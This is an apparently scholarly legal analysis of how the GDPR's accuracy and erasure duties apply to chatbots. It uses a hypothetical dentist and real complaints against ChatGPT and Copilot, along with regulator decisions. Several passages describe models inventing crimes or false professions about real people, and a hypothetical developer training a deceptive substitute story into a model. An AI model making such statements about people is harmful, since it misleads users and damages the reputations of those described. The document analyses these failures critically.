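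The purpose can also work against the controller, as it did in *Deldits*, summarised in the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-247/23* (2025). Hungary had recognised an Iranian national as a refugee on the basis of medical certificates, according to which the person was born female but had a male gender identity. The asylum authority registered the person as female and later refused to change the entry without proof of surgery. The CJEU left the Hungarian court to verify the purpose of the entry, but considered that if it was to identify the person, the entry would appear to refer to their lived gender identity, not the one assigned at birth. It also ruled that proof of surgery could not be required.

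Purpose and time both affect what a chatbot may state about Lindqvist's bankruptcy. "Marta Lindqvist went bankrupt" would be accurate in a history of local businesses. "Marta Lindqvist is bankrupt" would be inaccurate today, even if the model drew it from a notice that was correct when published. But no ordinary purpose makes the physiotherapist answer accurate, because a user who wants to know who she is or to book an appointment needs her real profession.

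### Who has to prove that the answer is false

In *TU and RE v Google*, the CJEU put the burden of proving inaccuracy mainly on the person who complains. Two managers of an investment group had asked Google to delist articles that criticised the group's business model and, they said, contained false claims. Google refused, partly because it did not know whether the articles were accurate. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-460/20* (2022) requires the person making such a request to establish that the information, or a part of it that is not minor, is manifestly inaccurate. But they need only produce evidence they can reasonably be expected to find, and they do not have to win a case against the publisher first.

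If the evidence is sufficient, the search engine must delist the article. It doesn't have to investigate, and it may refuse if the inaccuracy is not obvious. The person can then go to a supervisory authority or a court, and the search engine must warn users about any of those proceedings it knows of.

The judgment also limits the defence of free expression. *Erasure requests* (2022), a post on the English barristers' blog *Panopticon*, quotes paragraph 65, in which the Court held that the right to inform and to be informed cannot include a right to spread or have access to inaccurate information of this kind. The post adds that the analysis applies to statements of fact, because nobody can prove a value judgment. An answer that called Lindqvist a careless dentist would be personal data, because *Nowak* treats opinions that way, but she would have trouble showing that it was inaccurate.

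*TU and RE* and *Russmedia* seem to place the burden of proof on opposite sides, perhaps because their facts differ. In *TU and RE*, Google was linking to articles by identifiable publishers who might have been right, and readers had an interest in finding those articles. If Google had been required to remove every disputed article, anyone could have hidden true criticism by disputing it. An AI company whose model has invented a conviction is not linking to any such article. It would be odd to let the company demand proof that the statement is manifestly inaccurate when it has no reason to think the statement is true.

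Even on the stricter approach, Lindqvist could probably win. Her entry in the register of dentists would contradict the physiotherapist answer, and an official criminal-record certificate would contradict the accusation of fraud. *Deldits* similarly requires someone who seeks rectification to provide the relevant and sufficient evidence that a controller can reasonably ask for. But she can contest an answer only if she knows about it, and she may never see what the chatbot tells other people.

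### Can a disclaimer or a modest purpose lower the standard?

If the accuracy required depends on purpose, a developer could try to choose a purpose that requires little accuracy. It might describe its chatbot as a tool for generating plausible text, and warn under each answer that the chatbot can make mistakes.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) gave this argument some support in an April 2024 consultation on generative AI. It said that whether a model's outputs need to be accurate depends on what the model is used for. A model that helps game designers think up storylines does not necessarily need accurate outputs, while one that summarises customers' complaints does. But the ICO also expected developers to consider how people actually use the model, rather than assume that everyone uses it as intended, and to tell users how reliable the outputs are. The more users rely on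 the model for information, and not just inspiration, the more accuracy matters. The ICO was interpreting the UK's own version of the GDPR, and Woods notes that CJEU judgments from after 2020 don't bind UK courts.

The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce took a stricter view in its preliminary report of May 2024. It accepted that the purpose of training is not necessarily to provide accurate facts, but reasoned that users are likely to take ChatGPT's outputs about people as factually accurate and that the accuracy principle applies in any case. It considered warnings about invented content helpful for transparency but not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. The Austrian campaign group noyb likewise argues that a company cannot spread false information about people and then excuse itself with a disclaimer in small print.

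The comparison with the exam script in *Nowak* fails for invented statements, because that script faithfully recorded what Nowak had written. A sentence that falsely calls Lindqvist a convicted fraudster may serve a developer's purpose of producing plausible text, just as a wrong answer served the purpose of the exam, but it doesn't faithfully record anything about her. It is more like a mixed-up script, in which one person's failings appear under another person's name.

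A general chatbot has no single purpose. The same sentence might be harmless in a game but ruinous in an employer's background check. The purpose therefore has to come from how the chatbot is used, which is the sensible part of the ICO's position. When somebody asks who Lindqvist is, the company processes her name to tell the user about her, and it will struggle to argue otherwise if it advertises the chatbot as a way to find things out.

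Readers also can't tell from a warning which sentence is wrong. It appears under true and false answers alike, so regular users soon stop noticing it. A disclaimer has the same weakness under Jansen and Meyerdierks's test, because a note that mistakes are possible does not turn the biography above it into fiction.

A disclaimer could still count as one reasonable step, but Article 5(1)(d) requires *every* reasonable step, and others are available. *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, a 2026 opinion paper by Magnussen and Böhme, suggests penalising false answers about people more heavily than other errors when developers train a model on human ratings, and training models to refuse questions about people who are not famous. Neither measure would be perfect, and the second would make the chatbot less useful. But once a developer could reduce false statements about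 private individuals with moderate effort and loss of usefulness, it would struggle to explain why a warning was all it could reasonably do. After a complaint, the developer also knows about the specific error and must deal with it without delay.

### Eight ways to get a person wrong

Magnussen and Böhme use the term "personal data accuracy failure" for any output that contains inaccurate personal data. They collected reported cases from incident databases and noyb's complaints but found only a few, so they filled the gaps with known types of model error. They sorted the failures into eight dimensions. Some examples in their table are real cases, and others are illustrations.

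| Dimension | Error in the output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | A false fact about someone | ChatGPT called Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has no connection with any murder, a convicted murderer |
| Role | A real event, but the wrong part in it | Bing Copilot described Martin Bernklau, a court reporter, as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on |
| Relation | A real connection of the wrong kind | An award from a foundation turned Mark Walters into its treasurer |
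| Identity | Two people confused or merged | One biography combined the careers of two US senators called Grundy, a century apart |
| Time | Outdated or shifted information | Nicola Sturgeon appeared as Scotland's first minister in December 2024 |
| Location | The wrong place | A woman from Cambridge, Massachusetts, appeared as a UK resident |
| Context | Words or events moved to the wrong setting | A line from a Bob Marley song appeared as a confession in an interview |
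| Inference | An unsupported conclusion | A woman appeared as a mother only because she is a woman |

The physiotherapist answer contains errors of fact and location. The accusation of fraud may be invented, or it may distort a real event if a trace of the bankruptcy notice caused it. The GDPR treats these errors alike because a statement's accuracy doesn't depend on what produced it. The legal concept of inaccuracy is therefore broader than "hallucination", the usual technical term, which researchers define in conflicting ways. Some of those definitions exclude outdated information, mistaken identity or omissions, any of which can make a statement about a person inaccurate.

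Some failures mix false data with true data. Bernklau found that Copilot had given his real telephone number and home address alongside crimes it falsely attributed to him. The true details made the false ones easier to believe and more dangerous. He therefore had two separate complaints, one about accuracy and one about the disclosure of his address.

The cause of these errors matters more when a developer tries to prevent them. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), adopted in July for public consultation, recommends that controllers keep scraped training data accurate by using reliable sources, timestamping the data, and validating it before training. The draft covers private organisations that collect data from external websites to train generative AI.

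Timestamps could help a model present the bankruptcy as a past event, and reliable sources would keep out some rumours. But the notice about Lindqvist was correct and came from an official website, so the three measures would not have kept it out of the training data. They would not prevent the physiotherapist answer either, because, as Meyerdierks and Jansen point out, a hallucination is new content rather than a copy of an error in the training data. Kalai and colleagues' birthday example supports the same conclusion.

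Unlearning has a similar limit. Magnussen and Böhme think it can deal fairly directly with wrong facts, wrong places and outdated information, because the developer mainly has to remove something. Errors of role, relation, identity, context or inference are harder, because each part of the statement may be correct on its own. Deleting everything about court cases from Bernklau's record would have removed information about his career as well as the accusation.

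### The complaints against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, within months of ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. PPC Land (2026) reports that the regulator acted after a data breach and had wider concerns about the legal basis, transparency and age checks. The Garante also noted in its order that ChatGPT's information about people did not always match the facts.

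On 11 April the Garante conditionally suspended the ban. One condition was that OpenAI give people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a way to have false personal data in its answers corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. The Garante therefore already assumed that invented statements can be personal data. OpenAI introduced a procedure for requesting erasure but said it could not yet correct inaccuracies, and ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of the month.

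Other complaints followed. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) mentions one that the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik filed in Poland about invented details in his biography. In April 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of an unnamed public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. OpenAI had told the complainant that it could not correct the date. It could block certain prompts, such as those containing the complainant's name, but that would have blocked all other information about the person.

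A wrong birth date tests the accuracy principle more cleanly than a false accusation would, because a birth date is clearly a matter of fact and an error in it rarely hurts anyone. The duty in Article 5(1)(d) does not depend on damage. The GDPR also assumes that a controller can correct or delete a single inaccurate item. OpenAI's reply showed a gap between that assumption and the technology, since it offered a choice between leaving the error in place and removing the person from its answers.

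Harm was much easier to see in noyb's next case, a March 2025 complaint to the Norwegian authority. Holmen had asked ChatGPT about himself, and it answered that he had murdered two of his children and gone to prison for it. The story was false, but it included his full name and real details of his life, which made it recognisably about him. OpenAI had since given ChatGPT web search, and the chatbot no longer repeated the accusation, but noyb objected that the false information might still be inside the model. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output, adjust the model and pay a fine.

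Holmen's complaint isolates the legal questions unusually well because no website had published the story, so there was nothing to delist and no publisher to sue. The answer appeared factual, so it would be personal data under both Jansen and Meyerdierks's test and the wider view. OpenAI's main defences on accuracy would be a disclaimer and the fact that the answer had changed. The disclaimer would not be enough on the EDPB taskforce's reasoning. Jansen and Meyerdierks reported in October 2026 that the complaint was now with Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

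It is there because of the GDPR's rules on jurisdiction. A company with a main establishment in the EU answers to one lead authority for its cross-border processing. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act against it. On 15 February 2024 the DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European establishment and became the lead authority.

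Italy continued with its own case, and in November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. A court in Rome annulled the fine and the order on 18 March 2026. Its reasoning, published in May, relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion that an authority must transfer a pending case if the company acquires a main establishment in another member state before the final decision. The Garante had argued that this applied only to continuing infringements, not completed ones. The court disagreed because that distinction would require a judge to examine the merits of a case to determine which authority could investigate it. The court considered only jurisdiction, one of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal.

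The annulment is therefore not a finding that OpenAI complied with the GDPR. Even if the fine had stood, it would have settled little about invented statements, because the Garante's findings, as PPC Land lists them, did not include false answers about people. They concerned the unreported breach, the legal basis for training, transparency, age verification and OpenAI's failure to run an earlier information campaign.

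According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the Italian decision was the only final one any European authority had made about the period of ChatGPT's launch. When the court ruled, the Garante had not yet seen its reasons and could not say whether it would appeal. The Rome court noted that the other authorities with open investigations had passed their files to Ireland. The Austrian authority did the same with noyb's complaint about the birth date, so the Irish DPC now has to deal with that minor error as well as the accusation of murder.

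## Does replacing true data with invented data satisfy the duty to erase?

No court or supervisory authority has decided whether a company complies with Article 17 when its model stops giving the true fact about someone and gives a false one instead. The closest cases are in Ireland. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists the complaint about the wrong birth date as pending, and noyb lists Holmen's complaint as pending too. Another complaint against OpenAI, lodged in the Netherlands, ended in a settlement and not a ruling, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025). The Commission's review of its AI supervision, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), has headings for topics such as transparency, legal basis, the right to object and data minimisation, but none for erasure or accuracy. On 17 November 2026 Belgium's Autorité de protection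 des données announced an order against a chatbot company in *L’APD ordonnne à une application «Chatbot» de se conformer au RGPD*, but the order concerned training on users' sensitive conversations.

There are three plausible answers: the company has erased the data, it has not erased the data, or it has erased the data but then breached a different duty. The arguments for each rely on the GDPR's text, on guidance and on rulings about other kinds of record.

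Whether a case falls under the duty of erasure or the duty of accuracy matters in practice because the two are not equally strict. Article 17 has no exception for erasure that is technically hard. The accuracy principle requires only reasonable steps, and Article 25, on data protection by design, lets the controller take cost and the state of the art into account. Most companies would therefore rather defend themselves on accuracy than on erasure.

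### The argument that the data is gone

Lindqvist has a right to have her personal data erased, and she complained about a bankruptcy notice. Suppose the company has deleted the notice from its training files and altered the weights until the model mentions the bankruptcy no more often than a model that was not trained on the notice. The company then no longer holds the data she objected to. The statement that she is a physiotherapist is different information that didn't exist when she made her request, so nobody could have erased it then.

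Article 17 also doesn't entitle her to have a model output nothing about her. Costeja González won the delisting of links to two newspaper pages, but a search for his name could still return other results.

A model can also generate statements about people on whom it has no data. Barczentewicz gives the example of "John Smith" in *AI hallucinations, EU GDPR, and the importance of cautious optimism*. A model may infer from the name that he is a man and, if the user supplies a job title, estimate his year of birth from how senior the title sounds. Similar guesses about Lindqvist would come from the user's question and general patterns. If such guesses meant that erasure had failed, even retraining from scratch would not count as erasure, which would be a strange result.

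The computer scientists Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) argue in *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* that the law does not require a developer to retrain a model or otherwise remove the data's influence from it. In their view, anonymising personal information instead of deleting it makes it non-personal, and that satisfies the right to be forgotten. The Austrian authority accepted much the same argument about the insurer's customer record.

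### The argument that the processing never stopped

The opposite argument is that the chatbot still responds to Marta Lindqvist's name with a statement about her, as it did before the erasure. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation treat a dataset that includes someone's name as so plainly personal that the controller can skip the detailed tests. They define identifying people as distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. An employer who reads that Lindqvist committed fraud can treat her differently, just as he could after reading about the bankruptcy.

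The argument is stronger if Lindqvist objected under Article 21 to every use of data about her. Writing a new sentence about her would then be more of the same processing, and making the sentence false would not give the company the compelling grounds it lacks. The duties also continue after training. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) argue in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* that a model which memorises even a little personal data typically still falls under data-protection law at that stage.

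Suppose a customer asks a bank to erase her salary from its database, and the bank changes the entry from €52,000 to €31,000. This isn't erasure, because the bank still holds a salary figure for her, and that figure is now wrong.

The bank example is an imperfect comparison because someone at the bank typed in the second figure, while perhaps nobody at the AI company chose the word "physiotherapist". If every statement about a named person showed a failure to erase, a company that had never held anything about Lindqvist would breach Article 17 as soon as its chatbot guessed her profession. Article 17 would then in effect ban generating sentences about her, which its wording doesn't suggest.

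### A dummy name and a real name

The Max Mustermann decision gives substitution little support, because the insurer replaced the customer's name and not the facts about him. If the AI company's record is a name paired with a fact, it could change either half:

- (Marta Lindqvist, bankrupt) → (Max Mustermann, bankrupt)
- (Marta Lindqvist, bankrupt) → (Marta Lindqvist, physiotherapist)

Changing Lindqvist's name can take the information outside the GDPR, because readers learn that somebody went bankrupt but cannot tell who, provided no other detail identifies her. Changing the fact instead gives readers false information about Lindqvist, which the GDPR still covers.

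Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues propose a method that shows how much false data anonymisation can allow. The developer protects the training data, trains a base model on the protected version, and fine-tunes that model on the original data to make the final product. When someone asks for erasure, the developer fine-tunes the base model again on the original data without that person's records. Anything that remains about the person comes from the protected version.

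One protection they use is probabilistic k-anonymity. The software removes names, sorts the records into clusters of at least k similar people, and shuffles the details within each cluster that could help identify someone, such as age, postcode and profession. An intruder then has at most a 1/k chance of matching a record to the right person, or 20% if k is five. The bankruptcy might end up next to the age and postcode of a dental hygienist a few streets away. The resulting record may well be false as a description of any particular person, which doesn't matter because it carries no name, but it would be false personal data if it had Lindqvist's name on it.

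The claim that anonymising is enough therefore doesn't help a company whose model still answers under her real name. It may not help much with language models in general, because Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues tested their method on tables and images, where the software can find the column that holds a name, and web pages have no such column. They also write that approximate unlearning, which includes gradient ascent and training on random wrong labels, falls short of legal compliance because it offers only experimental evidence of forgetting. A developer who used these methods and relied on the paper's legal premise would have to answer that criticism.

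The EDPB is also cautious about the premise. It notes in its draft that a controller can anonymise data and keep the original, in which case the anonymisation does not limit how long the data are stored. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) gives 30 October as the end of the consultation.

A dummy name is also harder to use in a model than in a customer file. The company could replace "Marta Lindqvist" with an invented name throughout the training files and retrain the model. But if it picked an ordinary name, the model might attribute the bankruptcy to a real person with that name. The insurer avoided this risk because German speakers recognise Max Mustermann as a placeholder. Users would also still type in Lindqvist's real name. The retrained model would have no information about her, so its answer might be a guess.

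### The argument for two separate duties

The remaining view is that the company can comply with Article 17 and still break the law through its model's later outputs. The EDPB's draft gives the example of a bank that studies anonymised records of old loans and finds that people with certain characteristics tend not to repay. The bank applies this finding to a new applicant who was never in the records and infers that she is a high risk. According to the EDPB, the inference about the applicant is personal data, but the old records can still be anonymous. Similarly, a model's weights might contain nothing about Lindqvist while each answer about her is personal data, subject to its own duties.

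The accuracy principle is the duty that most obviously applies to an invented answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites the EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce for the view that technical difficulty does not excuse a controller from complying with it. Its practical rule is that companies deploying a model should be able to trace a statement about a person to a supporting source, or else mark the statement as unsupported. The physiotherapist answer has no such source. The work also concedes that the remedies "assume a record that can be corrected", which an invented answer may lack.

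Article 25 fills part of that gap because it applies earlier. It requires the controller to build the data-protection principles, including accuracy, into its technical and organisational measures, both when it decides how to process the data and while it processes them. An authority could therefore examine how the company chose its unlearning method without waiting for Lindqvist to discover a false answer, which she may never see.

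Companies can foresee these inventions. *The Right Tool for the Job* (2026), on choosing privacy measures for generative AI, gives the example of a personnel chatbot that makes a statement about an employee that no record supports. It lists "fabrication" as one threat and the inability to correct or erase the fabricated data as another. In Lindqvist's case, before the company made the model unlearn the bankruptcy, it should have asked what the model would say instead.

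Article 25 also refers to the state of the art. In the biology tests by Gu and colleagues, adding ReVa to RMU made refusals far more common. A developer that used RMU alone would therefore need a reason, such as evidence that ReVa failed on the developer's model or did too much damage elsewhere.

Gu and colleagues claim that fabricated substitutes mislead users more than stated uncertainty does. This claim comes from their definition of honesty, not from an experiment with users, but it is plausible. Someone who reads that Lindqvist is a physiotherapist in another city has no reason to look her up in the register of dentists, but might do so after reading that the chatbot has no information about her.

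The harm a false statement could cause affects what Article 25 requires, because the controller must weigh how likely and how severe that harm is. It doesn't affect whether the bankruptcy data is gone or whether the new statement is accurate. A company might reasonably tolerate an occasional wrong job title if preventing it would make the chatbot useless for thousands of questions it would otherwise answer correctly. Invented criminal convictions would be much harder to defend on that basis.

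### Substitutes trained in on purpose

So far, the physiotherapist answer has been an accident. Suppose instead that an engineer writes fifty sentences telling this story and trains the model on them until it repeats the story.

The argument that the data is gone fails here by its own standard. It relied on the idea that a model without Lindqvist's data might guess the same thing. But if the company took out the fifty sentences and trained again, the model would probably no longer say she is a physiotherapist. Its answer depends on data about her, just as it did when the notice was in the files. The company has replaced one set of personal data about her with another.

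The bank's altered salary entry is therefore a fair comparison. The file of fifty sentences is itself personal data, which the company created after Lindqvist objected, and it needs a legal basis. The company also knows that every sentence in the file is false, and it can hardly claim to have taken every reasonable step against inaccuracy when it produced the inaccuracy itself. If it writes to her that it has erased her data but doesn't mention the story it has put in their place, it also has a problem of fairness and transparency.

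Privacy engineers routinely falsify data on purpose, and a developer might cite this in defence of inventing data. Differential privacy, which Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues also use, adds random noise to data or results to hide how much any one person contributed. This shows that deliberate falsity is not unlawful in itself. But when a statistician adds noise to an average income, the published figure describes a group, and readers don't take it as a statement about any one person.

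The better defence of a decoy is that it hides the removal. If a model can answer questions about everyone else in town but not about Lindqvist, people may become curious about her. But the company would be protecting her by misinforming everyone who asks about her, including patients trying to find their dentist.

Gu and colleagues count both deliberate and accidental inventions as dishonest. That makes sense for users, who may see the same sentence either way. But the difference matters in law, because when the invention is accidental, the model may still hold nothing about the person.

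Many real cases will probably lie between the two. A company may choose a method because it scores well against a retrained reference model, while knowing that the method tends to produce false statements. No one wrote those statements, but the company should have expected them. Article 25 suits that situation better than Article 17 because the fault lies in the choice of method.

### Falsehoods that hint at the truth

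The model might now answer that Lindqvist's clinic went into liquidation in 2009. The clinic was never liquidated, and her own bankruptcy happened in a different year. Although the answer is false, it would give a landlord roughly the same impression as the true notice.

The EDPB's draft gives reasons not to accept replacing true data with invented data as erasure. Under the draft, a technique can identify someone without being perfectly accurate. The draft also warns that it is hard to tell whether inaccuracies are large enough to stop someone from linking records, because noisy data may leak information in unexpected ways.

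The comparison with a model that never saw the notice can reveal such hints if the tester counts how often each type of answer appears. Suppose the comparison model mentions a financial failure in 2 of 100 answers about Lindqvist, and the unlearned model does so in 35 of 100, with different years, sums and businesses each time and never the right ones. A tester who checked only for the correct date would wrongly conclude that the company had finished erasing the data.

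Missing answers can reveal the truth too. In one of the EDPB's examples, a line manager sees the totals from an anonymous staff survey that his whole team completed. Nobody rated the company culture above 3 out of 5, so he knows that they are all critical of it. A model could reveal a fact in a similar way if engineers had pushed it too hard away from the right answer. If a user asked a thousand times when Lindqvist went bankrupt, and the model gave every year from 2005 to 2015 except 2011, the user could infer that the answer was 2011. Retraining would not bias the model against that year. Most users would never ask so often, but a determined one could automate the questions.

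Hints of the truth can harm a person more than the truth would. Copilot presented Martin Bernklau, a court reporter, as guilty of crimes he had reported on, and a trace of Lindqvist's bankruptcy could similarly lead a model to claim that he was convicted of fraud. The company would then have failed to erase the bankruptcy and added a false accusation.

### What the person asked for

A narrow request strengthens the argument that the data is gone. If Lindqvist asked only for the removal of her bankruptcy, she accepted that the model might still describe her as a dentist, so a continuing link between her name and other information cannot show that the company failed to comply. The Austrian credit agency broke the law by deleting a man's whole record when he had asked it to delete only part.

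If she asked the company to stop using any data about her, and it has no grounds to refuse, the argument that the processing never stopped becomes much stronger. She no longer has to show that the physiotherapist answer contains a trace of the notice, because the answer is itself information about her. The company can reply that the answer did not exist until somebody asked, but it runs a system that will produce such an answer whenever anyone asks, and it knows from her request that she objects.

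The wide request would also be harder for engineers to meet. Making a model forget one fact about a person does not make it forget the others, so the company would have to find everything the model has learned about Lindqvist before removing it.

Sometimes people seek erasure because the data was false from the start, as in Holmen's complaint. If OpenAI removed the murder claims and the model then falsely accused him of arson, OpenAI could say that the data he complained about was gone. Regulators would probably reject that argument, because he objected to being falsely accused and the model would still be accusing him falsely.

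The history of the right supports him. *From Search Engines to Large Language Models* (Serdaroglu, 2025) traces Article 17 to a provision of the 1995 directive that let people have data corrected or erased if they were inaccurate, incomplete or unlawfully processed. So inaccuracy was a reason for erasure long before anyone spoke of a right to be forgotten. The GDPR keeps this connection in its accuracy principle, and Leiden Law Blog describes deletion as a proposed remedy for false AI output. It would be odd if a controller could carry out an erasure by creating the kind of data that people are entitled to have erased, because Lindqvist could then file a second request about the physiotherapist claim and a third about whatever replaced it.

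### The three answers about Lindqvist

The table assumes that the company deleted the notice from its files and used an unlearning method without training in any particular story.

| Chatbot's answer | If removing the old data is enough | If any statement about her is continued processing | If erasure and accuracy are separate duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) It has no information about her | Erased, provided the weights no longer hold the notice | Erased on the same condition, since the answer describes the model and not her | Erased on the same condition, with no statement about her to be inaccurate |
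| (b) She is a physiotherapist in another city | Erased, if a model that never saw the notice would be as likely to guess this | Not erased, because her name still leads to data about her | Erased, but the answer is inaccurate, and the company breaches Article 25 if it ignored a workable method that abstains more often |
| (c) She was convicted of fraud | Erased if the accusation is pure invention, but not if a trace of the bankruptcy prompts it | Not erased, and the new data is more harmful than the old | If pure invention, erased, with a serious accuracy problem and a stronger case under Article 25; if a trace prompts it, the company has breached the duty to erase as well |

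Answer (b) would fail in all three columns if engineers had trained the physiotherapist story into the model. Answer (a) passes in all three only if the notice is really gone.

The texts best support treating erasure and accuracy as separate duties. On this reading, each provision has a distinct role. Article 17 covers the data the company held, the accuracy principle covers what its chatbot now tells people, and Article 25 covers the choices that led from one to the other. This reading also fits the EDPB's distinction between anonymous data and a personal inference that somebody draws using it. But if the company trained the model on the substitute data, or if the false answers still reveal the bankruptcy, the better view is that the company has not erased her data at all.

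In practice, the two-duty reading depends on whether the company can show that an answer was invented rather than left over from the erased data. That may be impossible for a single reply. Because the GDPR requires the controller to demonstrate compliance, the doubt should count against the company.

The two-duty reading is legally weakest when a person has objected to all processing of her data. Anyone defending it must explain why a company that has to stop processing data about her may still generate new data, as long as it takes reasonable steps to make them accurate. One possible explanation is that Article 17 covers only data that exist when she makes her request. But each answer begins with a user's question that contains her name, and the company processes that name to produce a statement about her. A court that read Article 21 literally could find that her objection covers this processing.

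## Is it enough to filter the name or refuse to answer?

If Marta Lindqvist's objection covers every new statement about her, the AI company could comply by preventing its chatbot from making one, without having to find her bankruptcy in the model's weights. It could block her name, train the model to refuse questions about private people, or control which web pages the chatbot uses. All three are much cheaper than retraining. Regulators accept such measures to different degrees, but mostly as protection for the person, not as erasure.

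### What the companies promise

OpenAI publishes the most detailed procedure. Its *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* says that anyone, with or without an account, can ask the company to keep information about them out of ChatGPT's responses because it is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. They must send the information, links to chats that contain it, their reasons and proof of identity. OpenAI weighs their privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest, and may refuse. Although it uses the terms "erasure" and "right to be forgotten" for these requests, it commits only to keeping the information out of responses, not to deleting anything from the model's weights.

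Lindqvist would have a reasonable case. She is a private individual and the bankruptcy is old, and OpenAI counts both in favour of removal. But the notice came from an official source, and OpenAI gives weight to information that helps users judge someone's professional services. A false accusation of fraud should be easier to remove, although she would need reliable evidence because OpenAI does not investigate disputed facts itself. The required link to a chat is harder to provide, and she may never get one if the accusation appeared in one of her patients' conversations with the chatbot.

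Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says people may have the right to object to the processing of their data or to have inaccurate data in Gemini's responses corrected. They can apply through a help page or the "Report legal issue" option below an answer. Google warns that Gemini can present inaccurate information as factual. Google explains how to request a correction but not what it changes when it grants one.

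Anthropic is more open about the difficulty. It promises a "reasonable effort" to correct false personal data in Claude's answers but says this may not always be possible. It asks people who report an answer to send details such as a screenshot, the prompt and any web addresses the answer cited. The company does not link personal data in its training material to specific individuals, which limits its ability to find them, and it may decline a request if there is a public interest in the information. An older Anthropic notice stated that training taught Claude not to repeat personal data from its training material, even if prompted. The current notice makes a weaker but probably more accurate promise, listing individual privacy among the values that Claude may need to weigh.

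Meta offers the least. Saltman found in *Stop Meta AI From Using Your Facebook Data* that its form accepts only one kind of request, a concern about personal information in an AI response. He quotes Meta's statement that it does not let people "access, download, correct or delete" third-party information that may be used to develop its AI. Saltman writes for a company that promotes its own deletion tool, but the quoted words are Meta's. An earlier version of the form, which Tom's Guide describes in *How to stop Facebook from training its AI on your data*, included options to correct and delete such information.

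Meta's reason is that it does not store the information in a way that shows whose it is. Article 11 of the GDPR excuses a controller that cannot identify the person, unless the person supplies the missing information. Lindqvist could give Meta the question that makes the model repeat her notice and the address of the page where the notice appears.

Companies also train their models to refuse whole categories of question. OpenAI's *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in* gives addresses and contact details as examples of private information that the company trains its models to withhold, including some data that are already public. Such a rule needs no list of names and protects people who don't know that removal forms exist. But it would do little about answers (b) and (c), because a profession is not usually secret and a model that invents a conviction has no private record to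 withhold. Models trained to refuse can also answer when the user asks again, as they often did in the tests by Gu and colleagues.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

One weekend in late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". According to The Independent, it broke off the chat with the message "I'm unable to produce a response". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same problem with the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* found that it also happened with the name of Brian Hood, about whom ChatGPT had earlier made false statements, and concluded that OpenAI had hard-coded the block.

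The block depended on the exact wording. ZME Science reported that ChatGPT would discuss "David de Rothschild" at length and failed only when it began to write "David Mayer". Many people suspected that the environmentalist David Mayer de Rothschild had asked for the block, but he denied having made any request. Techdirt thought a more likely explanation was a theatre historian called David Mayer, who had been confused on terrorist watch lists with a Chechen militant who sometimes used that name.

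OpenAI removed the block on "David Mayer" within days, while several other names still produced the error. A news headline quoted by Mind Matters blamed a privacy tool that had gone "rogue". When The Independent asked ChatGPT for the reason, the reply listed "privacy concerns, data biases, and incomplete datasets" as possible reasons. This was probably a guess, since a model has no record of a filter that other software applies to its output.

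OpenAI's reply to the complaint about the wrong birth date had shown that it had little else to offer at the time. The Decoder reported in 2024 that OpenAI's new removal form did not guarantee that information would disappear from ChatGPT's outputs. OpenAI now asks which piece of information the person wants removed and where it appeared, which suggests a narrower tool than a ban on the name. OpenAI does not explain the technique on its help page, so it may still use a list of names.

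### When regulators accept a filter

France's supervisory authority, CNIL, accepts filters most explicitly. Its January recommendations, *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), start from the EDPB's position that people have rights over any model that is not anonymous. CNIL considers retraining the most effective response because it removes the data from the model itself. A company can handle several requests in one periodic retraining. If the next retraining comes after the deadline for responding to a request, the company can use a filter in the meantime.

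A company can also rely on a filter long term if retraining would be disproportionate. It must then show that the filter is effective and that users cannot get around it. CNIL acknowledges that filtering leaves the data in the model.

Two of its examples illustrate the balance between cost and harm. In the first, a public figure asks to be erased from a large language model that gives users correct information about people's public roles. Retraining would be very expensive, so the company may in principle refuse. In the second, a man discovers that a model built for insurers reveals the financial settlement of his claim. The company must in principle offer him a solution, even though he did not object to being in the training data.

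Lindqvist's case resembles both. The company's model is as expensive to retrain as the one in the first case, and she is a private person like the man in the second. CNIL would probably let the company keep its model but expect it to add a filter. It would take the fraud accusation more seriously than the physiotherapist answer, because it gives false accusations of crime as an example of harm that may lead someone to object.

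The legal argument for considering cost is less secure, since Article 17 has no exception for difficult erasures. CNIL reasons that the right to erasure essentially follows from the right to object, which a controller can override on compelling legitimate grounds, and it counts the company's freedom to conduct a business among those grounds. This reasoning works when the person's request rests on an objection, but less well when the company had no legal basis for using the data, because unlawful processing is a separate ground for erasure that doesn't involve weighing the company's interests.

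CNIL's position has changed and may change again. Its July 2024 draft, *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, discussed retraining but did not offer filters as an alternative. The draft would also have made the user, not the provider, responsible for personal data that a system inferred from the prompt instead of drawing on the model's memory. If the physiotherapist answer was a guess prompted by Lindqvist's name, she would have had to pursue each person who asked about her. In its 2026 recommendations, CNIL warns companies that if unlearning improves, they may have to grant requests they can refuse today, so a filter that is enough now may not be enough later.

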